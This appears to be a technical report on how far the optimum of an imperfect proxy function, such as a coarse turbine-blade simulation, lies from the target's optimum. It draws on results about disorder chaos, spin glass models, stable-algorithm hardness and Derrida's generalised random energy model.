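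**Fields on Euclidean space.** The last case is closest to the turbine blade. Chatterjee considers a field with variance 1 whose covariance has an upper bound that decreases to zero with distance, and assumes that the expected maximum over a ball of radius 1 is bounded. Let N be the largest number of points in the search region that are all more than 1 apart. If the covariance falls at least as fast as 1/ln(distance), then v is at most C/ln N. The Gaussian-shaped covariance from the first section falls much faster. If the covariance falls more slowly than 1/ln(distance), the bound on v has an extra term.

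A large region therefore has at most the variance of a list with one candidate per correlation length in every direction, up to the constant C. But C depends on the dimension and the covariance function. The theorem covers a region that grows in a fixed dimension, and it does not show how the shared location changes as the blade gets more coordinates.

### How the value survives

The identity from the first section holds whether or not the field is chaotic, so the expected target value at the proxy's best point is ρm. Chatterjee also bounds the deviation in a single draw: the probability that the target value at that point differs from ρm by x or more is at most 4 exp(−x²/(4σ²)).

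The target's best point usually differs from the proxy's because so many points score slightly below the proxy's maximum. For instance, in a list of 2^100 independent candidates, the expected maximum is about 11.5 (own estimates here and in the next paragraph). At ρ = 0.9, the candidate with the highest proxy score has an expected target value of 10.4. More than a hundred thousand other candidates have proxy scores above 10.4, and most of these have an expected target value of only about 9.4. But because there are so many, a few have unusually high values of R, the part of the target that the proxy does not predict, and the highest target value among them is about 11.5.

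The proxy's best point is thus an excellent choice in advance, but one of the many other candidates almost certainly has a higher target value. By choosing the proxy's best point, the engineer loses about one standard deviation, or a tenth of the best value, as the value retained of 0.9 implies.

Chatterjee uses a similar count to prove chaos in fields with strong dependence between points, provided the expected maximum is nearly as high as it would be for independent values. In such a field, the target's best point needs an exceptional value of R, which can only be found among the full set of points. Points close to the proxy's best point have values of R similar to the value there, so they vary too little to include an exceptional one. One example of such a field is the discrete Gaussian free field, a random surface over a grid in which neighbouring heights are strongly dependent.

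In the eigenvector example at ρ = 0.9, the proxy's best vector has a target value of about 90 per cent of the target's largest eigenvalue. This value is the average of the target's eigenvalues, weighted by the vector's squared coefficients when it is written as a combination of the target's eigenvectors. Because the proxy's and target's best vectors are nearly orthogonal, the weight on the top eigenvector is close to zero, so most of the weight must lie on the many other eigenvectors with high eigenvalues (own argument).

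### Chaos without near-equal peaks

Chaos is usually pictured as a landscape with many separate peaks of almost the same height, so that a slight disturbance changes which one is highest. Chatterjee proves part of this picture for fields whose covariances are never negative. Every chaotic sequence of such fields has a growing number of nearly unrelated points whose heights fall short of the maximum by a vanishing fraction of m. His proof repeatedly perturbs the field by a small amount, and each perturbation moves the best point far from the earlier ones. Because the total perturbation is small, each new best point must also be nearly optimal in the original field.

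The guaranteed number of points grows extremely slowly. In the NK landscape, guaranteeing ten such genomes takes a K above 10¹² (calculated here from Chatterjee's bound), and Chatterjee says that the theorem in its present form has no relevance for realistic N and K. *On multiple peaks and moderate deviations for supremum of Gaussian field* (2013) explores the connection further. Ganguly and Hammond report that later papers proved stronger lower bounds on the number of peaks.

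Physicists expected a stronger property, that distant points would have values within a small fraction of one standard deviation σ of the maximum. Chatterjee shows that this property implies superconcentration, and hence chaos, but that the converse is false. In his counterexample, an option consists of n choices, each from its own list of n independent normal values. The score is the sum of the chosen values divided by √n, giving it variance 1. The best option takes the highest value from every list. The maximum score has the same variance as the maximum of a single list, which tends to zero as n grows, so the field is chaotic.

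Suppose n is a million. At ρ = 0.9, the proxy and the target agree on the best value in only about a fifth of the lists, so the location shared is about 0.2. An option that differs from the best one in half of the lists scores at least about 30 standard deviations below it (own estimate). This loss is a small percentage of the maximum, which is about 4,860, but it is far too large for the two options to be rival peaks of nearly equal height. The landscape has only one peak, because improving the choices one at a time always leads to the best option. The best point moves so far because hundreds of thousands of small decisions change independently.

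The quadratic score also has a single peak, apart from changes of sign or phase that don't affect the score. Its other eigenvectors are saddle points, and a nearly level ridge leads from the second eigenvector up to the first. Such points still count as multiple peaks, because the definition requires only that they be high and far apart. In his 2009 paper on spin glasses, Chatterjee concedes that such a state need not lie in its own valley of low energy, which corresponds to a peak of the score.

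A field can also have many peaks without chaos. Chatterjee constructs an example from n unrelated groups of points whose maxima differ by a percentage that vanishes as n grows. One group's maximum still exceeds the others by a margin that grows like n^(1/6) standard deviations. A small perturbation cannot close this gap, and the field within the leading group is as stable as a linear function, so the best point stays close to where it was.

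Counting peaks is therefore a poor way for the engineer to predict whether the best blade will move. To test this directly, the engineer can use the decomposition V = ρU + √(1 − ρ²) R, draw several fresh random fields in place of R, combine each with the coarse score to make an artificial target, and search for its best shape. If these shapes have little overlap with the proxy's best, the real target's best shape probably has little overlap with it too. The test needs no fine simulations beyond those used to estimate ρ and the covariance function, but the search must find the true maximum, because getting stuck on different local peaks would look like chaos.

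## Spin glasses: exact optima and what algorithms reach

Linear functions have one broad peak, but when coordinates interact, even just in pairs, the proxy's best point can be unrelated to the target's. Physicists developed the theory of such functions to study spin glasses. The turbine engineer's function has a similar structure if the best shape for one cross-section of the blade depends on the shapes of the others.

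### The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model and its relatives

The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model gives every pair of variables a random preference for agreeing or disagreeing. For d variables, each −1 or +1, the score is

U(x) = (1/√(2d)) Σ aᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ,

where the sum runs over all i and j and the coefficients are independent standard normal variables. The preferences conflict. If variables 1 and 2 should agree, 2 and 3 should agree, and 1 and 3 should differ, at least one pair must lose.

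*Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning* (Montanari, 2026) surveys the uses of this problem outside physics. Maximising a quadratic function of ±1 variables includes the max-cut problem, which is to divide a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a fraction 1/(ln d)^c of the maximum for arbitrary coefficients, for some constant c > 0. Random coefficients are easier to analyse. Parisi's formula gives the limiting maximum, 0.763d, as the solution of a minimisation problem over functions.

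As with linear functions, let r = x·y/d be the overlap of two vectors. The covariance of U(x) and U(y) is (d/2)r², so the covariance-based overlap from the first section is r². Since U(x) = U(−x), the best points come in pairs x and −x, and only |r| matters.

The p-spin models replace products of two variables with products of p variables, which makes the covariance proportional to r^p. A mixed p-spin model adds several such terms, and its covariance is dξ(r), where ξ is a power series with non-negative coefficients. Linear functions have p = 1 and the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model has p = 2. Two vectors that agree on 90 per cent of their coordinates have r = 0.8. Their scores have correlation 0.8 for p = 1, 0.64 for p = 2 and 0.11 for p = 10, so as p grows the model more closely resembles a list of independent candidates. The maximum also gets closer to that of the list, rising from 0.80√d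 standard deviations for p = 1 to 1.08√d for p = 2, compared with 1.18√d for the list (own arithmetic for p = 2). In the spherical versions, x ranges over all vectors of length √d.

### Two correlated copies

Let the target V have the same form as U, with coefficients bᵢⱼ whose correlation with aᵢⱼ is ρ. The two functions have the same covariance shape, so the value retained is ρ, as in the first section. It took longer to find out where the best points of U and V lie.

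The first proof concerned tilted distributions rather than exact maxima. Draw x with probability proportional to exp(λU(x)) and y with probability proportional to exp(λV(y)), and write ρ = e^(−t). In his 2009 paper, Chatterjee proved that

E[r²] ≤ C d^(−κ), where κ is the smaller of 1 and t/(C ln(1 + Cλ)),

and C is a constant that he does not compute. At any fixed λ the exponent is positive for every ρ below 1, so the overlap vanishes as d grows. Two draws from the same tilted proxy behave differently, because under strong enough tilting their overlap does not concentrate near zero. Someone who samples the proxy twice may therefore get related vectors, while a sample from the proxy and a sample from the target are unrelated.

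Chatterjee also treated a proxy with a few completely wrong coefficients. If fresh values replace a random fraction q of the coefficients, E[r²] is at most C(1 + λ)/(q ln d). Neither result applies to the exact maximum, which corresponds to infinite λ, because as λ grows, κ in the first result shrinks to zero and the bound in the second grows without limit.

Later work closed this gap with the help of Parisi's formula. Chen and Sen (2018), in *Parisi formula, disorder chaos and fluctuation for the ground state energy*, covered the sphere. In every mixed model with only even p, and for every fixed ρ strictly between 0 and 1, the overlap of the two best points tends to zero as d grows. For p = 2 these points are the top eigenvectors from the previous section. Chen, Handschy and Lerman (2017), in *On the energy landscape of the mixed even p-spin model*, proved the corresponding theorem for ±1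 variables, with an explicit form for the probability of an exception:

P(|r| ≥ ε) ≤ K exp(−d/K).

The constant K depends on ρ, ε and the model, so the theorem does not determine how large d must be for a proxy with ρ = 0.99, or how quickly ρ may approach 1 as d grows. For the top eigenvector, the critical value of 1 − ρ is of order d^(−1/3), but neither paper derives such a scale for ±1 variables.

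Chen and colleagues get their theorem from a stronger statement about pairs of points. With overwhelming probability, every x and y with |r| ≥ ε satisfy

U(x) + V(y) ≤ max U + max V − ηd,

for some η > 0 that depends on ρ, ε and the model. Suppose that a search on the proxy and a search on the target each come within less than ηd/2 of their maximum. Their results must then have overlap below ε, since otherwise the sum would break the inequality. Stopping slightly short of the exact optimum does not bring the two points back together.

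The same method gives a lower bound on the number of good points. Chatterjee's theorem guarantees at least (ln d)^(1/8) nearly orthogonal vectors with values close to the maximum, but this bound reaches two only when d is about 10¹¹¹ (own arithmetic). Chen and colleagues prove that the number of such vectors grows exponentially with d.

Similar results hold when the coefficients are not normally distributed. Chen and Panchenko (2017), in *Disorder chaos in some diluted spin glass models*, studied how to divide a sparse random network into two equal groups with as many links as possible between them. If the network has enough links per node, redrawing even a small fixed share of the links makes every nearly best division of the old network almost orthogonal to every nearly best division of the new one.

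### High value at a right angle

In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model with ρ = 0.99 and large d, the target's value at the proxy's best point is 99 per cent of the target's maximum. But that point agrees with the target's best point on only about half of the coordinates, as a random vector would. In a linear function with the same ρ, the two points would agree on 95 per cent.

The following argument, which is not taken from a source, shows how a quadratic score allows this. Let A be the set of variables on which the two best points differ. Changing the sign of every variable in A leaves the product xᵢxⱼ unchanged if both variables are in A or both are outside it. Only the pairs that join A to the rest change sign. If such pairs contribute C to the target's maximum and all other pairs contribute S, then

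V at the target's best point = S + C, and V at the proxy's best point = S − C.

The second value is 0.99 times the first, so C, the contribution of the pairs that join A to the rest, is 0.5 per cent of the maximum. When A contains half of the variables, these pairs make up half of all pairs. The two blocks of variables therefore hardly affect each other at the optimum, and flipping one of them lowers the score by only 1 per cent. A typical split doesn't have this property, but there are about 2^d splits to choose from.

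The orthogonality does no harm to an engineer who wants a good blade, but it matters to someone who interprets the details of the winning design. In this model, a variable's value at the proxy's optimum does not help predict its value at the target's optimum. The same is true of its value relative to any other given variable.

### A shared linear term

In real problems, the two functions often share a trend, such as a preference for lighter blades. Physicists represent this with an external field, which adds the same term, h(x₁ + … + x_d), to both U and V. The correlation ρ then applies only to their random parts.

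With a field, the overlap on the sphere settles at a positive constant that solves an equation given by Chen and Sen. In the quadratic case, with the random part scaled as above, the equation has a simple solution (own derivation):

r = h² / (h² + 1 − ρ).

The highest score is √(1 + h²)·d. At the proxy's optimum, the random part contributes d/√(1 + h²) and the field contributes h²d/√(1 + h²). The target keeps a fraction ρ of the first contribution and all of the second, so its score there is (ρ + h²)/(1 + h²) times the highest score.

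| Field h | Increase in the maximum | Overlap, ρ = 0.9 | Overlap, ρ = 0.99 | Value retained, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 4.4% | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 41% | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

A weak trend has a large effect on where the maximum lies. With h = 0.3, the trend raises the maximum by only 4.4 per cent, but it raises the overlap at ρ = 0.9 from 0 to 0.47. Each function has many nearly equal peaks, and the trend adds more height to those closer to its direction, so both functions now tend to have their maxima there.

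In this quadratic example the overlap approaches 1 as ρ approaches 1, so optimizing a good enough proxy gives nearly the right point. Chen and colleagues prove that for ±1 variables the overlap instead stays below a constant q_h < 1, however close ρ is to 1. The field fixes part of the optimum, but even a tiny disagreement between proxy and target scrambles the rest. With a field, the maximum is also no longer superconcentrated, and its variance is again proportional to d.

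### The Edwards–Anderson model and its two overlaps

In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model every variable interacts with every other. The Edwards–Anderson model places the variables on a grid and lets only neighbours interact:

U(x) = Σ Jᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ, summed over neighbouring pairs,

with independent normal coefficients Jᵢⱼ. Physicists call a grid point a site and a neighbouring pair a bond.

Two points x and y can now be similar in two senses. The site overlap r compares their variables one by one. The bond overlap is the average of xᵢxⱼyᵢyⱼ over neighbouring pairs, which measures how often x and y match on whether two neighbouring variables are equal. The covariance of U(x) and U(y) is the number of bonds times the bond overlap, so the bond overlap is the location shared in the sense of the previous section.

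The two measures can differ widely. If we divide a large square grid into patches of 100 × 100 sites and flip a random half of the patches, the site overlap between the old and new vectors is about zero. Only about one bond in 100 joins two patches, and about half of those change, so the bond overlap is 0.99 (own calculation).

#### Bonds that keep their choice

Chatterjee's 2009 paper proves that, for every ρ > 0, the bond overlap in this model stays above a positive bound that does not shrink as the grid grows, including at the exact optimum. The variance of the maximum is proportional to the size of the grid, so the field is not superconcentrated.

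Arguin and Hanson (2019), in *Absence of Disorder Chaos for Ising Spin Glasses on Z^d*, extended the result to any continuous distribution of coefficients, for small enough changes, and identified a direct cause. If one of a variable's coefficients is larger in absolute value than all its others combined, the optimum must satisfy that coefficient's bond, because otherwise flipping the variable would raise the score. A slight change in the coefficients leaves that one dominant, so the two variables it connects keep the same relative sign. The other bonds cannot cancel this bond's contribution to the overlap, because their average contribution is never negative.

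Such bonds are common on a square grid, where each variable has four neighbours. With normal coefficients, a given bond outweighs the other three combined at a given end with probability exactly 1/12 (own calculation). A third of the variables therefore have a dominant bond, and the bond overlap for ρ close to 1 is at least about 0.08. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, each variable has d − 1 bonds of comparable strength, so none dominates when d is large.

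#### Distant sites

The site overlap does vanish. Chatterjee (2026), in *Spin glass phase at zero temperature in the Edwards–Anderson model*, proves that on a D-dimensional grid of side L, without fixed values at the edge,

E[r²] ≤ C / (L(1 − ρ))^D.

The proxy's best point and the target's are thus nearly orthogonal, compared site by site, once 1 − ρ is much larger than 1/L. He notes that simulations suggest an even smaller 1 − ρ may be enough.

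The proof explains why both results can hold. Take two sites i and j and ask whether they agree at the optimum. Draw any boundary that separates i from j, and reverse the sign of every coefficient that crosses it. The new optimum is the old one with every variable on i's side flipped, so the answer for i and j reverses. Now expand the answer as a sum of polynomials in the coefficients. A term that involves no coefficient on some such boundary must average to zero, because the reversal changes the answer but not the term. Every surviving term therefore contains an unbroken chain of bonds from i to j. Each link in the chain costs a factor of at most ρ, so

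|E[xᵢxⱼyᵢyⱼ]| ≤ ρ^(distance from i to j),

where x and y are the best points of proxy and target. For ρ = 0.9 the bound is 0.9 for neighbours and 0.005 for sites 50 steps apart. The proxy may predict local arrangements well, but it cannot predict how distant parts of the grid relate to each other.

No one knows yet how well the proxy predicts the local arrangements as ρ approaches 1. On an infinitely large grid, the bond overlap might approach 1 or some smaller number. Arguin and Hanson conjecture that it approaches 1 on the two-dimensional grid. Chatterjee proved that the share of changed bonds is at least of order √(1 − ρ)/√(ln L), but this bound doesn't settle the question because it vanishes as L grows.

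### Why stable algorithms stop early

These results all concern exact or nearly exact maxima. A real search may never reach them, since checking all 2^d vectors is impossible for even a few hundred variables. Huang and Sellke (2021), in *Tight Lipschitz Hardness for Optimizing Mean Field Spin Glasses*, ask how high a search can climb if small changes in the coefficients change its output only slightly.

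When an algorithm is run on two functions whose coefficients have correlation ρ, its two outputs have some overlap. Huang and Sellke call the algorithm overlap-concentrated if, for every ρ, this overlap hardly varies from one random draw to another. The class includes gradient ascent, Langevin dynamics (gradient ascent with added random noise), and approximate message passing, an iterative method built for large random matrices. The number of steps may be large but must not grow with d.

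A simplified argument shows why stability limits the score. Suppose that, above some level, high-scoring points for two correlated functions never have an overlap between 0.4 and 0.6. If the functions are identical, an algorithm gives the same output for both, so the overlap is 1 for outputs of full length. If the functions are independent and the algorithm has no built-in preference for any direction, the overlap is near 0. The average overlap changes continuously with the correlation ρ, so it equals 0.5 for some ρ. Because the overlap concentrates around its average, the actual overlap at that ρ is also close to 0.5. Two outputs with that overlap cannot both score above the level, so the algorithm cannot reliably exceed it. The argument does not apply to exact maximisation, because its overlap jumps from 1 to 0 as soon as the functions differ.

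To find the exact limit, which forbidden pairs alone do not give, Huang and Sellke use a family tree of functions in which closer relatives have more strongly correlated coefficients. A stable algorithm run on every function in the tree returns points whose overlaps form a matching tree. Above a score they call ALG, no sufficiently branched tree of high-scoring points exists. In models with only even p, an overlap-concentrated algorithm therefore has a negligible chance of exceeding ALG. Message-passing algorithms reach ALG on the sphere and, under a technical condition, for ±1 variables.

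On the sphere with no field, if each point's score has variance d, ALG is 2√((p − 1)/p) per variable for even p of at least 4. For p = 2, ALG equals the true maximum. The figures below are my own calculations from this formula and Chen and Sen's formula for the true maximum.

| p | True maximum per variable | ALG per variable | Share of maximum reached | Target value reached at ρ = 0.9, as a share of the target's maximum |
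|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 100% | 90% |
| 4 | 1.79 | 1.73 | 97% | 87% |
| 10 | 2.14 | 1.90 | 89% | 80% |
| 100 | 2.73 | 1.99 | 73% | 66% |

The last column follows from the rule that any search obtains a target score of ρ times the proxy score it reaches. For p = 4, the engineer loses more through the proxy's error than through the limits of the search. For p = 100, replacing the proxy with the target would raise the result from 66 to 73 per cent, while finding the proxy's true maximum would raise it to 90 per cent.

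In these models, almost all local maxima have scores close to ALG. Researchers widely believe that the function that solves Parisi's minimisation problem for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model is strictly increasing. If it is, ALG equals the true maximum for that model.

### How similar the outputs on proxy and target are

An engineer who runs the same search on proxy and target compares two outputs, not two optima. Write χ(ρ) for the expected overlap of the outputs. Huang and Sellke show that

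χ(ρ) = W₀ + W₁ρ + W₂ρ² + …, with every Wⱼ ≥ 0.

Here Wⱼ measures how much of the output comes from terms of degree j in the coefficients. The constant W₀ = χ(0) reflects built-in preferences, which make outputs similar even for unrelated functions. Since the curve is convex, it lies below the straight line between its ends:

χ(ρ) ≤ (1 − ρ)χ(0) + ρχ(1).

If an algorithm has no built-in preference for any location, its outputs on the proxy and the target have an overlap of at most ρ. The proof doesn't assume that the algorithm is stable or finds a high score, so the bound also applies to exact maximisation. Linear functions on a high-dimensional sphere reach the bound, while linear functions of ±1 variables fall below it, with an overlap of 0.71 at ρ = 0.9.

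Stability also gives a lower bound (own derivation). Suppose that changing the list of coefficients by a distance s never moves the output by more than τs. The slope of χ at ρ = 1 is W₁ + 2W₂ + 3W₃ + …, which equals the average squared sensitivity of the output to the coefficients, divided by d. The output has d coordinates, so this slope is at most τ². A convex curve lies above its tangent, and therefore

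χ(ρ) ≥ χ(1) − τ²(1 − ρ).

If τ² = 5 and the outputs have full length, a stable search run on the proxy and on the target at ρ = 0.99 gives outputs with an expected overlap of at least 0.95. The true optima of the two functions may still be orthogonal, so agreement between the two runs is no evidence that the optima are close.

This agreement weakens as the algorithm gets closer to the maximum. Where ALG equals the true maximum, a stable algorithm can come within any fixed percentage of it. But once its outputs score within ηd/2 of the maximum, the margin in the theorem of Chen and colleagues, they must be nearly orthogonal. By the lower bound, τ² must then be at least about 1/(1 − ρ), or 100 for ρ = 0.99, which means the algorithm must be very sensitive to small differences in the coefficients.

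### Hardness results from 2025

Huang and Sellke (2025), in *Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses*, study a wider class of algorithms, which compute each output coordinate as a polynomial in the function's coefficients and then round it to ±1. They prove that if the polynomials' degree grows more slowly than d, the probability of success tends to zero for several search problems. One is finding points with values close enough to the maximum in p-spin models of ±1 variables with a single even p of at least 4. Earlier results of this kind showed only that the probability of success stays below 1.

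Computer scientists often treat polynomials of degree D as a stand-in for algorithms that take time of order e^D. On that view, these problems need exponential time, as exhaustive search does. Huang and Sellke acknowledge that the heuristic has known counterexamples. They also could not combine their method with the family tree of 2021, so the exact threshold ALG still applies only to the narrower class of stable algorithms.

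In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, call a point stable if flipping any single variable would lower the score by more than a fixed amount. Exponentially many stable points exist, but the main theorem of "Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses" shows that polynomial algorithms of degree much smaller than d almost never find one. This remains true if a small fraction of the variables may violate the condition. On the sphere, Langevin dynamics also fails to find stable optima when its running time does not grow with d.

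This affects how good the proxy's solution is for the target (own argument). At any point chosen using the proxy alone, flipping a variable lowers the target by ρ times the amount it lowers the proxy, plus a random term with standard deviation proportional to √(1 − ρ²). At a stable point, when ρ is close to 1, the first term outweighs the second for nearly every variable, so few single flips would improve the target. At the points these algorithms reach, a fixed share of the variables can be flipped while lowering the proxy little or not at all. For many of those variables, the random term is negative and outweighs the first term, so flipping one would raise the target without raising the proxy.

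## The highest point when target and error have different correlation lengths

Unlike in the spin-glass models, the value retained can differ from ρ if the error varies over shorter distances than the target. A coarse mesh could easily produce such an error, because a slight change in a blade's shape shifts the mesh points and changes the numerical error, while the true efficiency barely changes.

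Let U = V + W on a box of side L in d dimensions. V and W are independent, with variances σ_V² and σ_W² and correlation lengths ℓ_V and ℓ_W. As before,

ρ² = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_W²).

The derivations and figures below are original to this report unless a source is named. The main formula is a leading-order heuristic for smooth fields. It assumes that L is much larger than both correlation lengths and that an exhaustive search finds the proxy's global maximum.

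### Two lengths as two levels

We replace V with a function that takes an independent normal value on each cell of side ℓ_V, and W with one that does the same on cells of side ℓ_W. We first consider the case where ℓ_W is shorter. Each target cell, which we call a region, then contains (ℓ_V/ℓ_W)^d error cells. The proxy score of an error cell is its own error plus the target value of its region.

For example, suppose the engineer varies only three of the blade's 85 numbers, with L = 10, ℓ_V = 1 and ℓ_W = 0.1. The box then has 1,000 regions of 1,000 error cells each, so a full search compares a million scores.

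This is the generalised random energy model with two levels. Derrida (1985) proposed the model in *A generalization of the Random Energy Model which includes correlations between energies* to add the correlations that his random energy model leaves out. He sorted the configurations into nested groups. A configuration's energy is a sum of random numbers, one for each level, and configurations in the same group share that group's number. Kistler (2014), in *Derrida's random energy models*, works through the two-level case with 2^(N/2) groups of 2^(N/2) configurations each. The three-number blade example has the same structure, with 1,000 regions of 1,000 cells each.

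### The proxy's maximum when the error varies faster

Write a = ln(L/ℓ_V) and b = ln(L/ℓ_W). There are e^(da) regions and e^(db) error cells. The expected number of regions with target value near v is, to leading order, exp(da − v²/(2σ_V²)). The expected number of error cells with target near v and error near w is exp(db − v²/(2σ_V²) − w²/(2σ_W²)). A combination of v and w occurs somewhere in the box only if neither number is far below one:

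v²/(2σ_V²) ≤ da, and v²/(2σ_V²) + w²/(2σ_W²) ≤ db.

The proxy's maximum is the largest v + w that meets both conditions. Kistler explains that the second condition alone is not enough because it allows target values so high that no region is likely to have them. The expected number of cells can still be large, because a region that did have such a value would contribute many cells.

If only the second condition matters, the largest sum is √(σ_V² + σ_W²) · √(2db), and target and error contribute in proportion to their variances. The target's contribution is

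v = ρσ_V √(2db).

The target's own maximum is σ_V√(2da), so

value retained = ρ √(b/a) = ρ √(ln(L/ℓ_W) / ln(L/ℓ_V)).

This solution meets the first condition when ρ² ≤ a/b. For larger ρ², the first condition limits v to the target's maximum, σ_V√(2da), and the error adds its highest value within one region, w = σ_W√(2d(b − a)). The value retained is then 1 to leading order.

In the example, a/b = ln 10 / ln 100 = 0.5. With ρ² = 0.3, the target's value at the proxy's highest point is √0.6, or about 0.77, of the target's maximum, compared with 0.55 if the correlation lengths were equal. With ρ = 0.89, ρ² is 0.79, which is above 0.5, so the cap applies and the proxy's global maximum lies where the target is near its own maximum.

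A rapidly varying error does less harm because each region contains many draws of it. The largest of 1,000 errors is nearly the same from one region to the next, so the regions differ mainly in their target values. But for a weak proxy, the error's spread is large enough that an exceptional error can still put the proxy's highest point in a region with mediocre target values.

Derrida found the same two cases by counting configurations at each energy. Dorlas and Dukes (2001), in *On The Generalised Random Energy Model*, proved the conditions on v and w for any number of levels. They also report that the final formula in an earlier rigorous analysis by Capocaccia, Cassandro and Picco fails to distinguish the two cases when there are two levels.

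### A near-best region with a misleading score

Take σ_V = 1 and σ_W = 0.5 in the three-number example, so that ρ² = 0.8. At the proxy's maximum, the target is √(6 ln 10), or 3.7, the error is 1.9 and the proxy score is 5.6. Multiplying the score by the shrinkage factor from the first section gives a predicted target value of 0.8 × 5.6 = 4.5, which is more than the target's maximum. The actual ratio of target to score is two thirds. The engineer gets nearly the best blade available, but its result on the fine mesh would be lower than expected.

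Strong optimisation also raises the proxy score without improving the blade. Derrida showed that in this case the system freezes twice as the temperature falls, first into a few groups and later into a few configurations within them. For a search that tilts a uniform distribution over the box by exp(λU), the first freezing happens at λ = √(2da)/σ_V, or 3.7. By then the target has reached its maximum, and the average proxy score is 4.6. The second freezing happens at λ = 7.4, where the average proxy score is 5.6. All of that increase comes from the error.

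The two cases also differ in whether the proxy and target share their best region. When the cap applies, the proxy's best region must have a target value close to the maximum, and it is often the target's best region too. With ρ² = 0.8 and two levels of equal size, the probability that the two regions are the same is about 0.63 in the limit of many cells. Below the cap this agreement disappears, as it does in fields with disorder chaos. Kistler notes that the highest configurations then all belong to different groups, and the proxy's best region is one of a growing number with similar target values.

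At ρ² = 0.5, on the boundary, the proxy's maximum has the same leading-order height as for independent values, but Kistler shows that the best configurations never come from the best groups. In standardised units, their groups fall short of the best by an amount that doesn't grow with the number of cells. For the blade, the target falls short by on the order of one standard deviation, which becomes a smaller fraction of the maximum as the maximum rises.

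### When the error varies more slowly

If ℓ_W is longer than ℓ_V, the large cells belong to the error and each contains many target cells. The conditions become

w²/(2σ_W²) ≤ db, and v²/(2σ_V²) + w²/(2σ_W²) ≤ da,

where a is now larger than b. If the first condition does not bind, target and error again contribute in proportion to their variances. This gives v = ρσ_V√(2da), and the value retained is ρ. The condition binds when 1 − ρ² is larger than b/a. The search then goes to a region with nearly the highest error and finds the best target value there, σ_V√(2d(a − b)). In both cases,

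value retained = the larger of ρ and √(1 − ln(L/ℓ_W) / ln(L/ℓ_V)).

A slowly varying error is nearly the same at all points within a region, so it hardly affects comparisons between them. The engineer may search the wrong part of the box but still finds one of the best blades in that part.

For a box of side 100 and a target with ℓ_V = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Correlation length of the error | Value retained, ρ² = 0.3 | Value retained, ρ² = 0.5 | Value retained, ρ² = 0.8 |
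|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

To leading order, the value retained is lowest, at ρ, when the target and error have equal correlation lengths. It rises above ρ as soon as the error's length drops below the target's. If the proxy is good, making the error's length moderately longer than the target's doesn't change the value retained.

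Real errors may combine several correlation lengths. *Much ado about Derrida's GREM* (Bovier and Kurkova, 2004) determines which levels matter by plotting the variance accumulated from the coarsest level downwards against the logarithm of the number of cells, then covering the points with the tightest concave curve. Levels whose points lie below the curve merge with their neighbours. By Dorlas and Dukes's solution, merged levels contribute to the maximum in proportion to their variances. With two lengths and an error that varies faster than the target, the only intermediate point is (a/b, ρ²), and the cap applies when this point lies above the diagonal.

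### Box size, dimension and search budget

The advantage of a fast error shrinks as the box gets wider. If ℓ_W is a tenth of ℓ_V, the factor √(b/a) is 1.41 for a box ten target lengths wide, 1.15 for one a thousand lengths wide, and 1.08 for one a million lengths wide. As the box grows with both lengths fixed, the value retained approaches ρ, because the extra draws of the error within each region matter less compared with the growing number of regions.

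Dimension cancels out of the formula, because both a and b are multiplied by d. The absolute shortfall does depend on it. When the cap does not apply, the shortfall is

σ_V √(2d ln(L/ℓ_V)) · (1 − value retained),

which grows as √d. For ρ² = 0.3 and L = 10, it is 0.48√d standard deviations of the target, or about 1 in four dimensions and 4.8 in a hundred. When the cap applies, the leading-order shortfall is zero, and only smaller corrections remain.

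Exhaustive search is realistic only in a few dimensions. With all 85 numbers free, the example would have 10¹⁷⁰ error cells. If the engineer instead tries n random shapes, with n below the number of error cells, the same argument applies with ln n in place of db, and the value retained is ρ√(ln n / (da)), again capped at 1. For a million shapes, ln n is 14 and da is 196, which gives about 0.27ρ. With this many shapes, almost no region is sampled more than once, so the search amounts to choosing among independent candidates. Local search on the same fields behaves differently (see the next section).

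### What is known about smooth fields

The theory of maxima of smooth fields supports the cell count in low dimension, even though smooth fields don't have cells. Chatterjee proves a rough version for the Euclidean fields in his chaos paper, where the expected maximum lies between two constant multiples of √(ln N), and N is the number of separated points, as before. He does not compute the constants, so his result confirms how the maximum grows with box size but cannot determine a ratio such as √(b/a).

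Adler and Taylor's approximation is much sharper. It uses the Euler characteristic of the set of points where a field exceeds a level u. In two dimensions, this is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. When u is high, the set is usually empty, and otherwise it is usually one small piece without holes. Its Euler characteristic is then 0 or 1, so the expected value is close to the probability that the maximum exceeds u. *The mean Euler characteristic and excursion probability of Gaussian random fields* (2012) credits Adler and Taylor (2007) with proving this for smooth fields of constant variance. Cheng (2015), in *Excursion Probability of Certain Non-centered Smooth Gaussian Random Fields*, extends the result to fields with a non-zero average, such as a trend in favour of lighter blades, and derives explicit formulas for rectangular boxes.

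For the Gaussian-shaped covariance from the first section, the main term of the expected Euler characteristic at a high level is

(L/(ℓ√π))^d · u^(d−1) · exp(−u²/2) / √(2π).

Setting this equal to 1 and taking logarithms gives

u²/2 = d ln(L/ℓ) + (d − 1) ln u − (d/2) ln π − ½ ln(2π).

The first term on the right is the logarithm of the number of cells. In a fixed dimension, this term dominates as L/ℓ grows, so the heuristic gives the correct leading order of each field's maximum. In three dimensions, the full formula gives an expected maximum for a standardised field of about 3.9 when L/ℓ = 10 and 5.5 when L/ℓ = 100. The cell count gives 3.7 and 5.3, but the ratio of the larger maximum to the smaller is 1.41 by either method.

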